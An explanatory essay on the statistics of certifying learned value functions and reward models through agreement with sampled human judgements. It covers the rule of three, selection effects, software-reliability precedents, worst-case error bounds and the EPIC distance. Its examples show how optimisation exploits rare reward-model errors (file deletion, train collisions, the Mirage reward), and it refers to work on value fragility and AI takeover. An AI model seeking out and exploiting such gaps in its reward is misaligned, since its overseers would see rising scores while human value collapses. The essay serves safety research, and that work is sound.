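# Can agreement with sampled human judgements certify a learned value function?

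## What is tested and what a certificate would claim

A value function assigns each state of the world, or each output of a computer system, a number for how good it is. Developers of AI systems rarely write such a function by hand, because what people want is too hard to put into a formula. Instead, they train a system to reproduce human judgements, then compare its scores with judgements held out of training. A good match gives them some reason to trust the learned function. The strength of that reason, and the uses it covers, depend on what a match on a sample can prove.

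In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a mind that shared almost all human values but lacked one, such as the dislike of boredom, could fill the future with a single experience replayed over and over. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues formalized this idea in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026). They defined tests of agreement with human values and proved that functions with terrible consequences can pass them.

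### A reward model as the everyday case

The most common learned value function is the reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number for the answer's quality. Developers often build it by replacing a language model's final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single score, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics involved.

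The network is trained on pairs of answers to the same question. In one example from the survey, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One chatbot answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source, and the human rater prefers this answer. Training on many such pairs adjusts the network so that the preferred answer tends to get the higher score. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that a rater picks answer 1 over answer 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)), where s₁ and s₂ are the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being picked. If one answer leads by 3 points, its chance is about 95%.

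Only the difference between scores enters that formula. Adding 10 to every score leaves the model's fit to the data unchanged, so raw scores have no natural zero, and we can't measure how far they are from human value without a common scale. The human value function, f, is the one the designers want the system to have, and the learned value function, g, is the one that training produced. Both take values between 0 and 1. In one model, Cross and colleagues set 0 as the worst imaginable outcome and 1 as the best, whether or not any state reaches them. In another, they rescale each function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. Both scales are easy to define, but a developer who has seen only a sample of raw scores has to guess where 0 and 1 fall.

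Any difference between g and f is a misspecification, but a test on ranked pairs detects only some of these differences. If g were the square of f, it would order every pair correctly and still be off by as much as 0.25 (where f is 0.5, g is 0.25).

### How an agreement test runs

In its general form the test has five steps.

1. The tester chooses a test distribution, meaning a probability distribution over cases, and draws N cases from it that played no part in training.
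2. People judge each case, which supplies a value of f for it.
3. The tester computes g on the same cases and counts a disagreement wherever the two numbers differ by more than a tolerance α.
4. The share of disagreements in the sample serves as an estimate of the disagreement rate β, the probability under the test distribution that g and f differ by more than α.
5. The tester accepts g if that share is below a limit set beforehand, and otherwise rejects it.

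For reward models, the judgements are usually choices between two answers, so a disagreement is a pair in which the model scores the rejected answer higher. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, with ties counting as half.

LM Arena, a company that collects people's votes between rival chatbot answers, trained a reward model on more than five million human comparisons. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this model on human choices it had not seen. It picked the human winner in 73.9% of 195 pairs on coding, 71.5% of 200 on miscellaneous specialist topics and 74.2% of 376 on everyday queries. People also disagree with one another, so some of the mismatches are probably due to noise in the human judgements.

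These percentages depend on the cases as well as on g. Li and colleagues left out every pair that the human voters had called a tie and used language models to select the prompts, so the percentages hold for clear-cut choices on selected questions. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 mostly new prompts, and most of them require a reward model to pick the one right answer out of four. Models that had led the older RewardBench scored lower on it by 20 points or more. Part of the drop comes from the format, since guessing yields 25% with four answers and 50% with two. But the best model's scores also varied by task, averaging 84.1 and ranging from 66.3 on obeying precise instructions to 98.4 on spotting off-topic answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, similarly warns that a model can have high accuracy on held-out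 preferences and still fail systematically on one group of prompts or for a minority of raters.

### Three claims a developer might draw from a pass

A certificate is a stated guarantee about g that follows from the test result and a list of assumptions. After a pass, a developer might want to claim any of the following:

- g usually agrees with f on cases like the tested ones;
- g is close to f everywhere, so that the worst-case error ε, the largest gap over all states whether sampled or not, is small;
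- optimising g gives outcomes that f rates well.

The test bears directly only on usual agreement, which is enough for some purposes. Li and colleagues use their reward model to score answers that 18 chatbots have already written, so occasional errors make the ranking less precise but don't affect the answers. Developers build most reward models to optimise against them, and for that they need the claim about outcomes.

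An optimiser is any process that shifts probability towards states that g scores highly. In best-of-m, a simple example, a language model writes m answers, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the top one. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. Cross and colleagues cover all such processes with one definition, which has three conditions when g is bounded. At optimising power k = 0, the probabilities are unchanged. As k grows, the expected value of g never falls. As k grows without limit, all the probability moves to states where g is arbitrarily close to the top of its range. Their standard example, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k·g) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Reinforcement learning on a reward model normally includes a penalty for departing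 from the original language model, and the exact solution of that penalised problem is a Boltzmann optimiser with k equal to one divided by the penalty's weight.

Suppose a program tidies a user's files, and the world can end up in one of three states. The example gives the worst state the top score, a device borrowed from the proofs of Cross and colleagues.

| State | Probability under the test distribution | f | g |
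|---|---|---|---|
| Files in order | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Files untouched | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Files deleted | 0.01 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two functions agree exactly on 99 cases in 100, so β is 0.01 for any tolerance below 1. With a limit of 5% and a sample of reasonable size, g passes almost every time. The Boltzmann optimiser then starts from the test distribution. The last column gives the selection pressure C, the largest factor by which the optimiser raises the probability of any case relative to the test distribution.

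| k | Expected g | Expected f | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.745 | 0.735 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 0.971 | 0.259 | 71 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 100 |

Mild optimisation makes people better off. At k = 10, files in order have mostly replaced untouched files. But the probability of deletion, tiny at first, grows faster than any other, and past some point it dominates. Human value then collapses while g keeps rising, so a developer who watched only g would see steady improvement throughout.

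Regret is the human value lost by optimising g instead of f. In the limit it is 0.9 here, since optimising f would have ended with the files in order. A function like this g, whose unlimited optimisation drives expected human value to its minimum, is catastrophic; if expected human value ends at or below some level η, the function is η-catastrophic. (Cross and colleagues describe the gap between the best possible f and η as the maximum regret. As η is a ceiling on the human value that remains, the gap is really the least regret one can expect.)

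Best-of-m shows most plainly why passing the test gives so little protection. A tester who averages over 100 cases drawn from the table finds about one disagreement and accepts the value function. Best-of-100 keeps only the highest-scoring case, so it returns deleted files whenever they appear among the hundred, which has a 63% chance of happening. Some evaluators allow for this. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, reports best-of-N accuracy alongside the ordinary pairwise accuracy, and its best-of-N measure fails a whole case if a single wrong answer ranks above the preferred one. This test is harder, but it still covers only answers that somebody thought to include.

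The test can also reject a function that would lead to a good result. Suppose g had scored untouched files at 0.1 and everything else correctly. At a tolerance of 0.2, the disagreement rate would be 39% and any sensible tester would reject g, yet optimising it without limit would still leave the files in order. The result of heavy optimisation depends on where g peaks, which the disagreement rate hardly measures. A small worst-case error, ε, would rule out the disaster in the table, where ε is 1. But ε covers states that nobody sampled, so a sample cannot establish that it is small without further assumptions.

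This problem does not depend on the numbers in the example. A state can have a high g because f is high there or because g overstates f, and picking states by their g selects for both. Liu and colleagues make the same point about reward models, and add that the optimised language model starts to write answers that were rare or absent in the preference data, so nothing had corrected their scores. They conclude that held-out accuracy on pairs is not sufficient by itself for good results after optimisation. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on the training distribution and how well it does so on the distribution that optimisation produces. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, argues more generally that two functions may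 be correlated within a restricted set of options, but extreme optimisation searches a far larger set, where the correlation can fail. He adds that this does not conclusively show that every function under heavy optimisation must be exactly right, and that a full argument would need to say much more about when and why the correlation fails.

### Functions one can query and values one must infer

So far the tester could ask for g at any state. A reward model permits this, since anyone with access can feed it a text that no person would write and read off the score. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) call values explicit when their holder can write down the reward or value function, and implicit when the holder can only act or answer questions about preferences.

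What a tester can prove depends on this distinction. Brown and colleagues count a robot as aligned if, from every starting state, its behaviour loses at most a fixed amount of human value compared with the best possible behaviour. This is a claim about outcomes, which is the kind a developer wants. They show that a short test can establish it exactly, with no loss allowed, if the robot is perfectly rational and its rewards are a weighted sum of features that the human also knows. The tester can then ask the robot for the weights, sample rewards, the values of states and actions, or preferences between courses of action. If the tester can only watch what the robot does, exact verification is impossible, because infinitely many reward functions lead to the same best behaviour and a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour.

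Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption of rationality, which makes the reward even harder to infer from behaviour. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward; a trivial one produces it whatever the reward. Preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem, because an agent that competently pursues a reward acts exactly like one that pursues the opposite reward and gets every decision backwards, and the second description is hardly longer than the first. Inferring the reward therefore requires some assumption about how the agent plans or what it wants, and observations of its behaviour cannot supply that assumption.

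This affects agreement tests on both the model side and the human side. A certificate for a reward model covers only the reward model. The language model that developers train with it is a separate system with no score to read off, so they must infer any aims it has acquired from its behaviour. On the human side, nobody can inspect f directly, so the tester collects people's answers and treats each one as a reading of f. Treating answers this way is an assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say observation cannot supply.

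## What a sample of judgements can establish

Suppose a tester draws N cases independently from the test distribution, people judge every case correctly (real raters are noisier and sometimes biased), and g agrees with f to within the tolerance α on all of them. The disagreement rate β could still be above zero, because the sample may have missed the cases where g is wrong. Elementary probability limits how large β can plausibly be.

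### The 3/N bound

A function with disagreement rate β agrees on one random case with probability 1 − β, and on N independent cases with probability (1 − β)^N. The tester rules out every β that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The largest β that survives solves (1 − β)^N = 0.05, so

β = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety tests of language models and traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Showing that β is below 1 in 100 takes 299 clean judgements. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956, or about 30,000.

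The 95% confidence is a property of the procedure, meaning that whatever the true β, a tester who follows this rule announces too low a bound in at most 5% of samples. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases the number of judgements needed from 30,000 to about 69,000, whereas a bound ten times smaller requires ten times as many.

The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions d, the number of possible states or the complexity of g. So 30,000 judgements give the same bound for a program that tidies files as for a reward model that can score any text. The bound also doesn't depend on how far the errors exceed α, since a disagreement counts once whether g is off by slightly more than α or by the whole scale.

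If the sample contains some disagreements, the tester computes the Clopper-Pearson limit, which is the largest β that would still produce that many or fewer at least 5% of the time.

| Disagreements seen | 95% upper limit on β | Limit when N = 30,000 | Judgements needed to show β below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | 1.0 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 1.6 in 10,000 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/N | 2.1 in 10,000 | 63,000 |
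| 3 | 7.8/N | 2.6 in 10,000 | 78,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/N | 5.7 in 10,000 | 170,000 |

Current reward models are far from the top row. LM Arena's model missed about 26% of 376 everyday pairs, which puts the upper bound near 30% if every miss counts against the model. A test with no misses on over five million judgements, as many as LM Arena used for training, would lower the bound to 6 in 10 million. For a company with that many judgements, the model's errors are a bigger obstacle to certifying a small β than the supply of judgements.

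### Independence and stopping

The bound assumes independent cases. Test sets often contain families of similar prompts written from one template, and a model tends to get either all of a family right or all of it wrong. The usual correction, which Kaur describes as an approximation, divides N by 1 + (family size − 1) × (correlation within a family). With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 30,000 judgements then count as about 8,800 independent ones, and the bound rises to 3.4 in 10,000.

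What the tester counts as a case also matters. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic. The card reports harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts, but Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all. The card therefore gives a rate per prompt, between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence, but readers cannot work out the rate per answer, which is what users would experience.

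The tester must also fix N in advance. Suppose β is exactly 1 in 10,000, and a tester who finds one disagreement in the first 30,000 cases continues to 47,000, hoping to meet the limit for one disagreement. This second chance raises the probability of accepting g from 5% to 7.6%. For developers who want to look at the results as they arrive, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper limit that holds at all times simultaneously with the stated confidence. A developer can therefore check the limit after every case and stop when it is low enough.

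### Errors the sample misses

The error region is the set of states where g and f differ by more than α. The test misses this region if no sampled case falls inside it. If the region has a probability of one in a million, 30,000 independent draws will all miss it with probability (1 − 0.000001)^30,000, or about 97%.

| Probability of the error region | Escapes 1,000 cases | Escapes 30,000 cases | Escapes 1,000,000 cases |
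|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | almost never | almost never |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 5% | almost never |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 74% | almost never |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 97% | 37% |

A clean sample is therefore strong evidence against common errors and weak evidence against rare ones. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model produces harmful output at some rate with the hypothesis that the true rate is half as high. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 520 prompts without a harmful output divide the odds on the higher rate by about 14. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result divides the odds by only about 1.3. Kaur uses the first result to argue against critics who treat safety benchmarks as nearly worthless, and that seems right for failures of that frequency. Rare errors still matter if an optimiser will act on g, because the optimiser can make them common.

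Two statements about such tests are both true, though they can seem to conflict:

- For any fixed error region of positive probability, some N will probably expose it.
- For any fixed N, some error region of positive probability will probably escape.

If an error region has probability p, about 3/p cases will expose it with 95% probability, but the tester doesn't know p and so can't use this to choose the sample size N. For any N the tester chooses, a region with probability below 0.05/N has at least a 95% chance of being missed. With 30,000 cases, that includes any region rarer than 1 in 600,000. Certifying that g has no error region would require an N large enough to expose every possible region, and no such N exists. A clean result therefore supports β ≤ 3/N but not β = 0, however large the sample.

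The second statement fails if the tester knows a minimum probability for every state. In a finite world sampled uniformly, any error region is at least as probable as a single state, so about three random judgements per state are enough. (Judging each state once would take fewer judgements and leave no doubt.) But a world described by 20 yes-or-no facts has 1,048,576 states and needs about 3.1 million random judgements, and one described by 100 has more than 10^30 states. For finite worlds with no perfect state, Cross and colleagues show that excluding every catastrophic function requires β below one divided by the number of states, which means agreement in every state.

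Li, Hays and colleagues find the same order of dependence when a tester looks for new kinds of failure. If the possible outputs are countable, the chance that the next case reveals a new kind falls to zero as testing continues. But nobody can guarantee in advance how far it will have fallen after N cases, because it can stay near 1 if the system has enough rare kinds of failure. A useful bound therefore has to use the test results. The Good-Turing estimate, from 1953, does this by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by N. If 30,000 cases turned up 12 kinds of failure once each, the estimated chance of a new kind on the next case would be about 4 in 10,000.

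### Choosing g with the test that certifies it

So far g was fixed before anyone looked at the test cases. Suppose instead that a developer trains 1,000 candidate functions, runs them all on the same 30,000 cases and keeps one that passes. If every candidate has a β just above 1 in 10,000, each has about a 5% chance of a clean sample, so around 50 of them pass. Whichever one the developer keeps, the reported bound of 1 in 10,000 on its β is false.

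A union bound accounts for the number of candidates. The probability that at least one bad candidate passes is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of passing, 1,000 × (1 − β)^N. Keeping that sum below 5% requires N of about ln(20,000)/β, or 9.9/β, so the required sample grows from 30,000 judgements to about 99,000. A million candidates would require about 168,000. The bound holds however similar the candidates are.

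Choosing g on one sample and then testing it on 30,000 fresh cases usually requires fewer judgements. If g fails and the developer submits another candidate, the 5% has to be divided among the repeated tests.

Training is itself a search among a huge number of candidates. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings. A union bound over all of them requires about 110 trillion judgements to show that β is below 1 in 10,000. The basic bound therefore requires cases that were not used in training.

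The amount of feedback the developer gets from the test also matters. If the developer learns only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass, 1,000 attempts involve at most 1,000 candidates, since a run of failures can lead to only one next attempt. If the developer sees which cases failed, they can fit g to those cases, and the number of possible candidates grows much faster. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studies AI agents that reuse a benchmark to check changes to themselves, and uses a union bound to divide the permitted error among several confidence limits.

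### The precedent in software reliability

Engineers faced the same arithmetic when computers began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a program whose probability of failure on a 10-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. At that limit, the program would run for about 10 billion hours between failures on average. Waiting for one failure would take about 1,141,550 years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

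Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by asking what an observer should believe. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for t hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours is one half. The observer therefore needs a billion failure-free hours to believe that the median time to the next failure is a billion hours. A shorter test is enough only if the observer starts with strong confidence. Someone who concludes from a thousand-hour test that the median is a million hours must more or less have believed that already.

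The two papers also examine ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this for an experimental program and found that it would need 23 fixes to reach the target, the last for a bug that would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that frequent faults appear first, so the ones that remain are rare. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

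Separate teams could also write three versions and let the majority decide, but the versions may not fail independently. If each failed independently once in a million runs, two would fail together about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Reward models trained on the same comparisons may also fail together, so averaging them may not remove their errors. A developer's good record helps only modestly. After ten successes in ten projects, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of an eleventh success at 11/12.

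Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to process it, engineers could test it to the one-in-a-billion standard in about 1.3 years. This is little help with a learned value function, because a person has to judge each case, which is slow.

In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe two opposite replies. Some engineers reject failure probabilities for design faults and want better working practices instead. Others defend existing aviation certification, which relies on good practice without a demonstrated failure rate, on the grounds that testing is infeasible. Littlewood and Strigini accept neither reply, because comparing practices also requires estimating how often approved systems will fail. They deny having set a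 universal limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, though readers often suppose they did; the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Faster computers have since made much longer tests possible, but more of the doubt is then about the test oracle, which decides whether each answer is correct and in an agreement test is the human judge.

A more practical response is to rely less on the software. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s did not let designers assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, a level that 30,000 trials without a failure can establish. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability the system needed. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* likewise recommends building systems whose reliability does not depend directly on unmeasurable quantities.

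Several recent works apply this reasoning to AI. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024, updated 2025) conclude that testing alone is insufficient where people need very high confidence. They also call for a thorough understanding of how the critical components work internally, which is hard to achieve for a large neural network. Kaur examined eight safety test suites, none with more than 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, but none is large enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

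*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tests language models against a standard of 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000. Some models had no failures on certain question templates in 100,000 evaluations. By the rule of three, that result only shows a failure rate below 3 in 100,000, and showing that a model meets the standard would take about 300,000 evaluations without a failure.

A clean test record establishes even less about repeated use unless we know how one attempt affects the next. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous multi-stage task. In their example, the agent fails all ten trials at each of four stages, and the evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record supports that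 claim for up to 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one stage. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same forty failed trials support the claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a stage in real use than in the test, an assumption the test does not check.

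## Three measures of how far two value functions differ

The rule of three puts a ceiling on the disagreement rate β. But how much human value an optimiser can lose depends on how large the errors are and where they lie, as well as how common they are. Three measures cover most of what people mean when they call g close to f:

- The disagreement rate β is how often |g(x) − f(x)| exceeds α under the test distribution.
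- The average error is the mean of |g(x) − f(x)| under the same distribution.
- The worst-case error ε is the largest value of |g(x) − f(x)| over all states.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error and β limit each other. The average error is at most α + β, because the cases within tolerance contribute at most α and the rest at most β. With α = 0.05 and β = 1 in 10,000, it is at most 0.0501. β is at most the average error divided by α, so an average error of 0.001 means at most 2% of cases are off by more than 0.05. The average error is never larger than ε, and β is zero if ε is no larger than α. But neither β nor the average error limits ε.

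Cross and colleagues give an example in which an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, with four possible settings. The best setting, worth 0.9 to humans, sends both trains straight on, and the worst, worth 0, makes them collide. Their catastrophic g matches f on three settings but gives the collision a score of 1. With two switches, g is wrong in a quarter of the settings, and a tester would soon notice. Suppose instead that the railway has 20 switches, and so 1,048,576 settings, and that g is still wrong in only one, a collision. We can compare this g with a second learned function, h, which is off by 0.02 in every setting, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

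| Measure, with all settings equally likely | g | h |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate at a tolerance of 0.01 | about 1 in a million | 100% |
| Average error | about 0.000001 | 0.02 |
| Worst-case error | 1 | 0.02 |
| Human value lost by choosing the top-scoring setting | 0.9 | at most 0.04 |

An agreement test at that tolerance would almost certainly accept g and would always reject h, but only g leads to a collision. The first two measures weight each error by its probability under the test distribution, and an optimiser changes those probabilities. ε does not depend on probabilities, so an optimiser cannot increase it.

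### Why maximising g loses at most 2ε

Suppose g is within ε of f everywhere. Let x be the available option with the highest human value, and y the option with the highest g, which the optimiser picks. Then

f(y) ≥ g(y) − ε ≥ g(x) − ε ≥ f(x) − 2ε.

The first step holds because g overstates the value of y by at most ε, the second because y has the highest g, and the third because g understates the value of x by at most ε. So the optimiser's choice is worth at most 2ε less than the best available option. If the optimiser finds only an option whose g is within δ of the highest, the loss is at most 2ε + δ.

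Two options are enough to reach the bound. Let A be worth 0.6 and B 0.4, and let ε be 0.1. If g understates A by 0.1 and overstates B by 0.1, both score 0.5, and an optimiser that breaks the tie in favour of B loses 0.2, which is 2ε. If B is worth 0.401 instead, it scores 0.501, so the optimiser must pick B and loses 0.199.

The loss is often smaller than 2ε. The same argument shows that it cannot exceed the error at y minus the error at x, counting overstatements as positive, so an error that is the same everywhere causes no loss. If every error lies between −0.01 and +0.03, the loss is at most 0.04, although 2ε is 0.06.

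The proof holds for any number of options, any number of dimensions d and any optimising power k. It also holds for any menu of options, provided the comparison is with the best option on that menu.

### Approximation and generalisation

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise it. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, take the law to predict that optimising an imperfect proxy beyond some critical point worsens performance on the true objective. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, discusses the related claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation.

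A reader of Carlsmith's essay replied with the 2ε bound. If g is close to f everywhere, maximising g gives nearly the best result, however extreme the optimisation. Goodhart problems therefore need a g that is badly wrong somewhere, and the reader concluded that they are problems of generalisation, not of approximation. The usual stories fit this. In one, the British in India pay for dead snakes to reduce the number of snakes, and people start to farm them. The count of dead snakes was a reasonable measure while people were catching wild ones, but it failed completely once the farms existed. In another, Soviet planners reward nail factories by the number of nails, and the factories make huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

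Whether value is fragile depends on what "slightly different" means. If it means a small ε, then for bounded functions the bound refutes the claim that value is fragile. If it means a small β or a small average error, the railway example shows that a slight difference can lead to the loss of all value.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) puts more weight on approximation errors, which training always leaves because the model cannot represent the objective exactly, the data are limited, and the training procedure does not find the best fit. It concludes that the resulting gap between proxy and intended goal makes general-purpose AI a candidate for strong Goodhart failure. Given the 2ε bound, this conclusion follows only if the errors are also large somewhere the optimiser can reach. They may well be, since training usually minimises an average over the data, and the average error can be small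 even when ε is 1.

In presenting their results informally, Cross and colleagues accept that a bound on the worst-case error would exclude the most severe catastrophes. They doubt that anyone could enforce one. The worst-case error is a property of the whole set of states, and a change to g in one small region can alter it drastically. (The proof of their theorem on continuous worlds uses such a change, a narrow spike.)

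A random sample can give an upper limit on the average error, but its largest gap is only a lower limit on ε. With 30,000 judgements, the tester can be 95% confident that the true average error is at most 0.007 above the sample average, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of numbers between 0 and 1. If the largest gap in the sample is 0.03, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 1 case in 10,000 has a larger gap, but can't tell how large those gaps might be. In the railway example, 30,000 random settings have less than a 3% chance of including the one that g gets wrong, so the tester will probably find no gap even though ε is 1. An upper limit on ε would require an extra assumption, such as that g and f change only gradually from one state to the next.

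### What counts as small

Even a known ε can be misleading, because whether 0.015 is small depends on the scale. Suppose 0 stands for the worst imaginable world, perhaps a galaxy full of torture, and 1 for the best, perhaps a galaxy full of happy lives. Human extinction, which leaves nobody to enjoy or suffer anything, could then be near the middle, say at 0.50, and a flourishing humanity on one planet only slightly higher, at 0.52. These figures are invented, but any scale with such distant ends will put the futures people usually discuss in a narrow band.

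With ε = 0.015, g could score flourishing at 0.505 and extinction at 0.515, so an optimiser choosing between the two would choose extinction. The theorem still holds, since the loss is 0.02 and 2ε is 0.03. An agreement test with a tolerance of 0.02 would find no disagreement. To rule out the reversal, ε would have to be below 0.01, but a person who can place a world only to the nearest 0.05 cannot supply values of f that precise.

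The reversal matters only when the optimiser has no option that is much better. If a future worth 0.60 is also available, its g is at least 0.585, well above the highest g extinction can have, so the optimiser will not choose extinction. It can choose extinction only if the best available option is worth 0.53 or less. The same ε therefore protects better against extinction when a system could fill a galaxy with happy lives than when its choices affect only the Earth. Even for the first system, the permitted loss of 0.03 is larger than the whole difference between flourishing and extinction.

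On a different scale, the same two functions look completely different. Apply the other scale that Cross and colleagues use, stretching each function to run from 0 to 1, with flourishing and extinction as the only two states:

| Scale | f: flourishing | f: extinction | g: flourishing | g: extinction | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst and best imaginable worlds | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.515 | 0.015 |
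| Each function stretched over the two options | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The optimiser makes the same choice in both rows, but the error looks negligible in the first row, while the second shows that the choice loses everything at stake. Stretching helps only if the set of states is limited to those the system can bring about. If the set also includes the two galaxies, f goes back to 0.52 and 0.50. A developer who reports an ε should therefore say what 0 and 1 stand for, and compare 2ε with the difference between the best and worst available options.

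### EPIC, a distance that ignores rescaling

The scale can also make a harmless function look bad. If g = f/2 + 0.1, the worst-case error can be as large as 0.4, but g ranks the options in the same order as f, so optimising g loses nothing. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), that is zero in such cases.

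EPIC compares reward functions, which assign a number to each step an agent takes from a state s, by an action a, to a next state s′. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change which behaviour is best. Potential shaping, which assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, does not change it either. The agent gains Φ when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves, so over an endless run the added terms cancel except for the Φ of the starting state, which the agent cannot affect.

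The calculation has three steps.

1. Replace each reward R(s, a, s′) by R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)], where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. Rewards that differ only by shaping become identical.
2. Draw steps from a coverage distribution, which the tester chooses, and compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards.
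3. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for none and 1 for exact opposites.

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the first step just subtracts a constant if the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches. The distance between f and g then depends only on their correlation. This distance is 0 for g = f/2 + 0.1 and 1 for the g that reverses flourishing and extinction.

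Gleave and colleagues also prove a regret bound. If an agent behaves optimally for g, the total human reward it loses is at most

16 · K · ‖f‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖f‖ measures the typical size of the human rewards. K is a number large enough that, for every step and at every time, K times the step's probability under the coverage distribution is at least its probability under optimal behaviour, whether for f or for g. It plays much the same role as the selection pressure C. For a fixed K, the regret goes to zero as D does. But K can be enormous. With uniform coverage, the guarantee is only that K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 10 million for 1,000 states and 10 actions.

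On the 20-switch railway, if the values of f have a standard deviation of 0.2, the EPIC distance between f and the catastrophic g is about 0.002 under uniform coverage. An optimiser of g always chooses the one setting that g gets wrong, so K is at least 1,048,576. The bound is therefore more than 40,000 times the typical reward, even before dividing by 1 − γ, so it permits any loss.

Gleave and colleagues tested this dependence on coverage in a simulated maze, where an agent must get round a wall to reach a goal. They built a reward function, Mirage, that matches the true one except near one rarely visited state, where it gives a higher reward than the goal. They measured Mirage's distance from the true reward using steps from a random agent, an expert and a mixture of the two. They then trained agents on Mirage. For comparison, agents trained on the true reward scored −5.2.

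| Reward function | Distance, random agent | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

With steps from the random agent or the expert, Mirage looked closer to the truth than either learned function, although it produced far worse behaviour. Steps from the mixture revealed the problem, because the agent often got round the wall and then wandered off. The learned functions' distances changed by less than a factor of two between coverage distributions. EPIC therefore worked well on the errors that training produced but failed on one designed to escape it. Gleave and colleagues conclude that any black-box method, including watching a trained agent, can base its predictions only on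 the steps it visits in testing.

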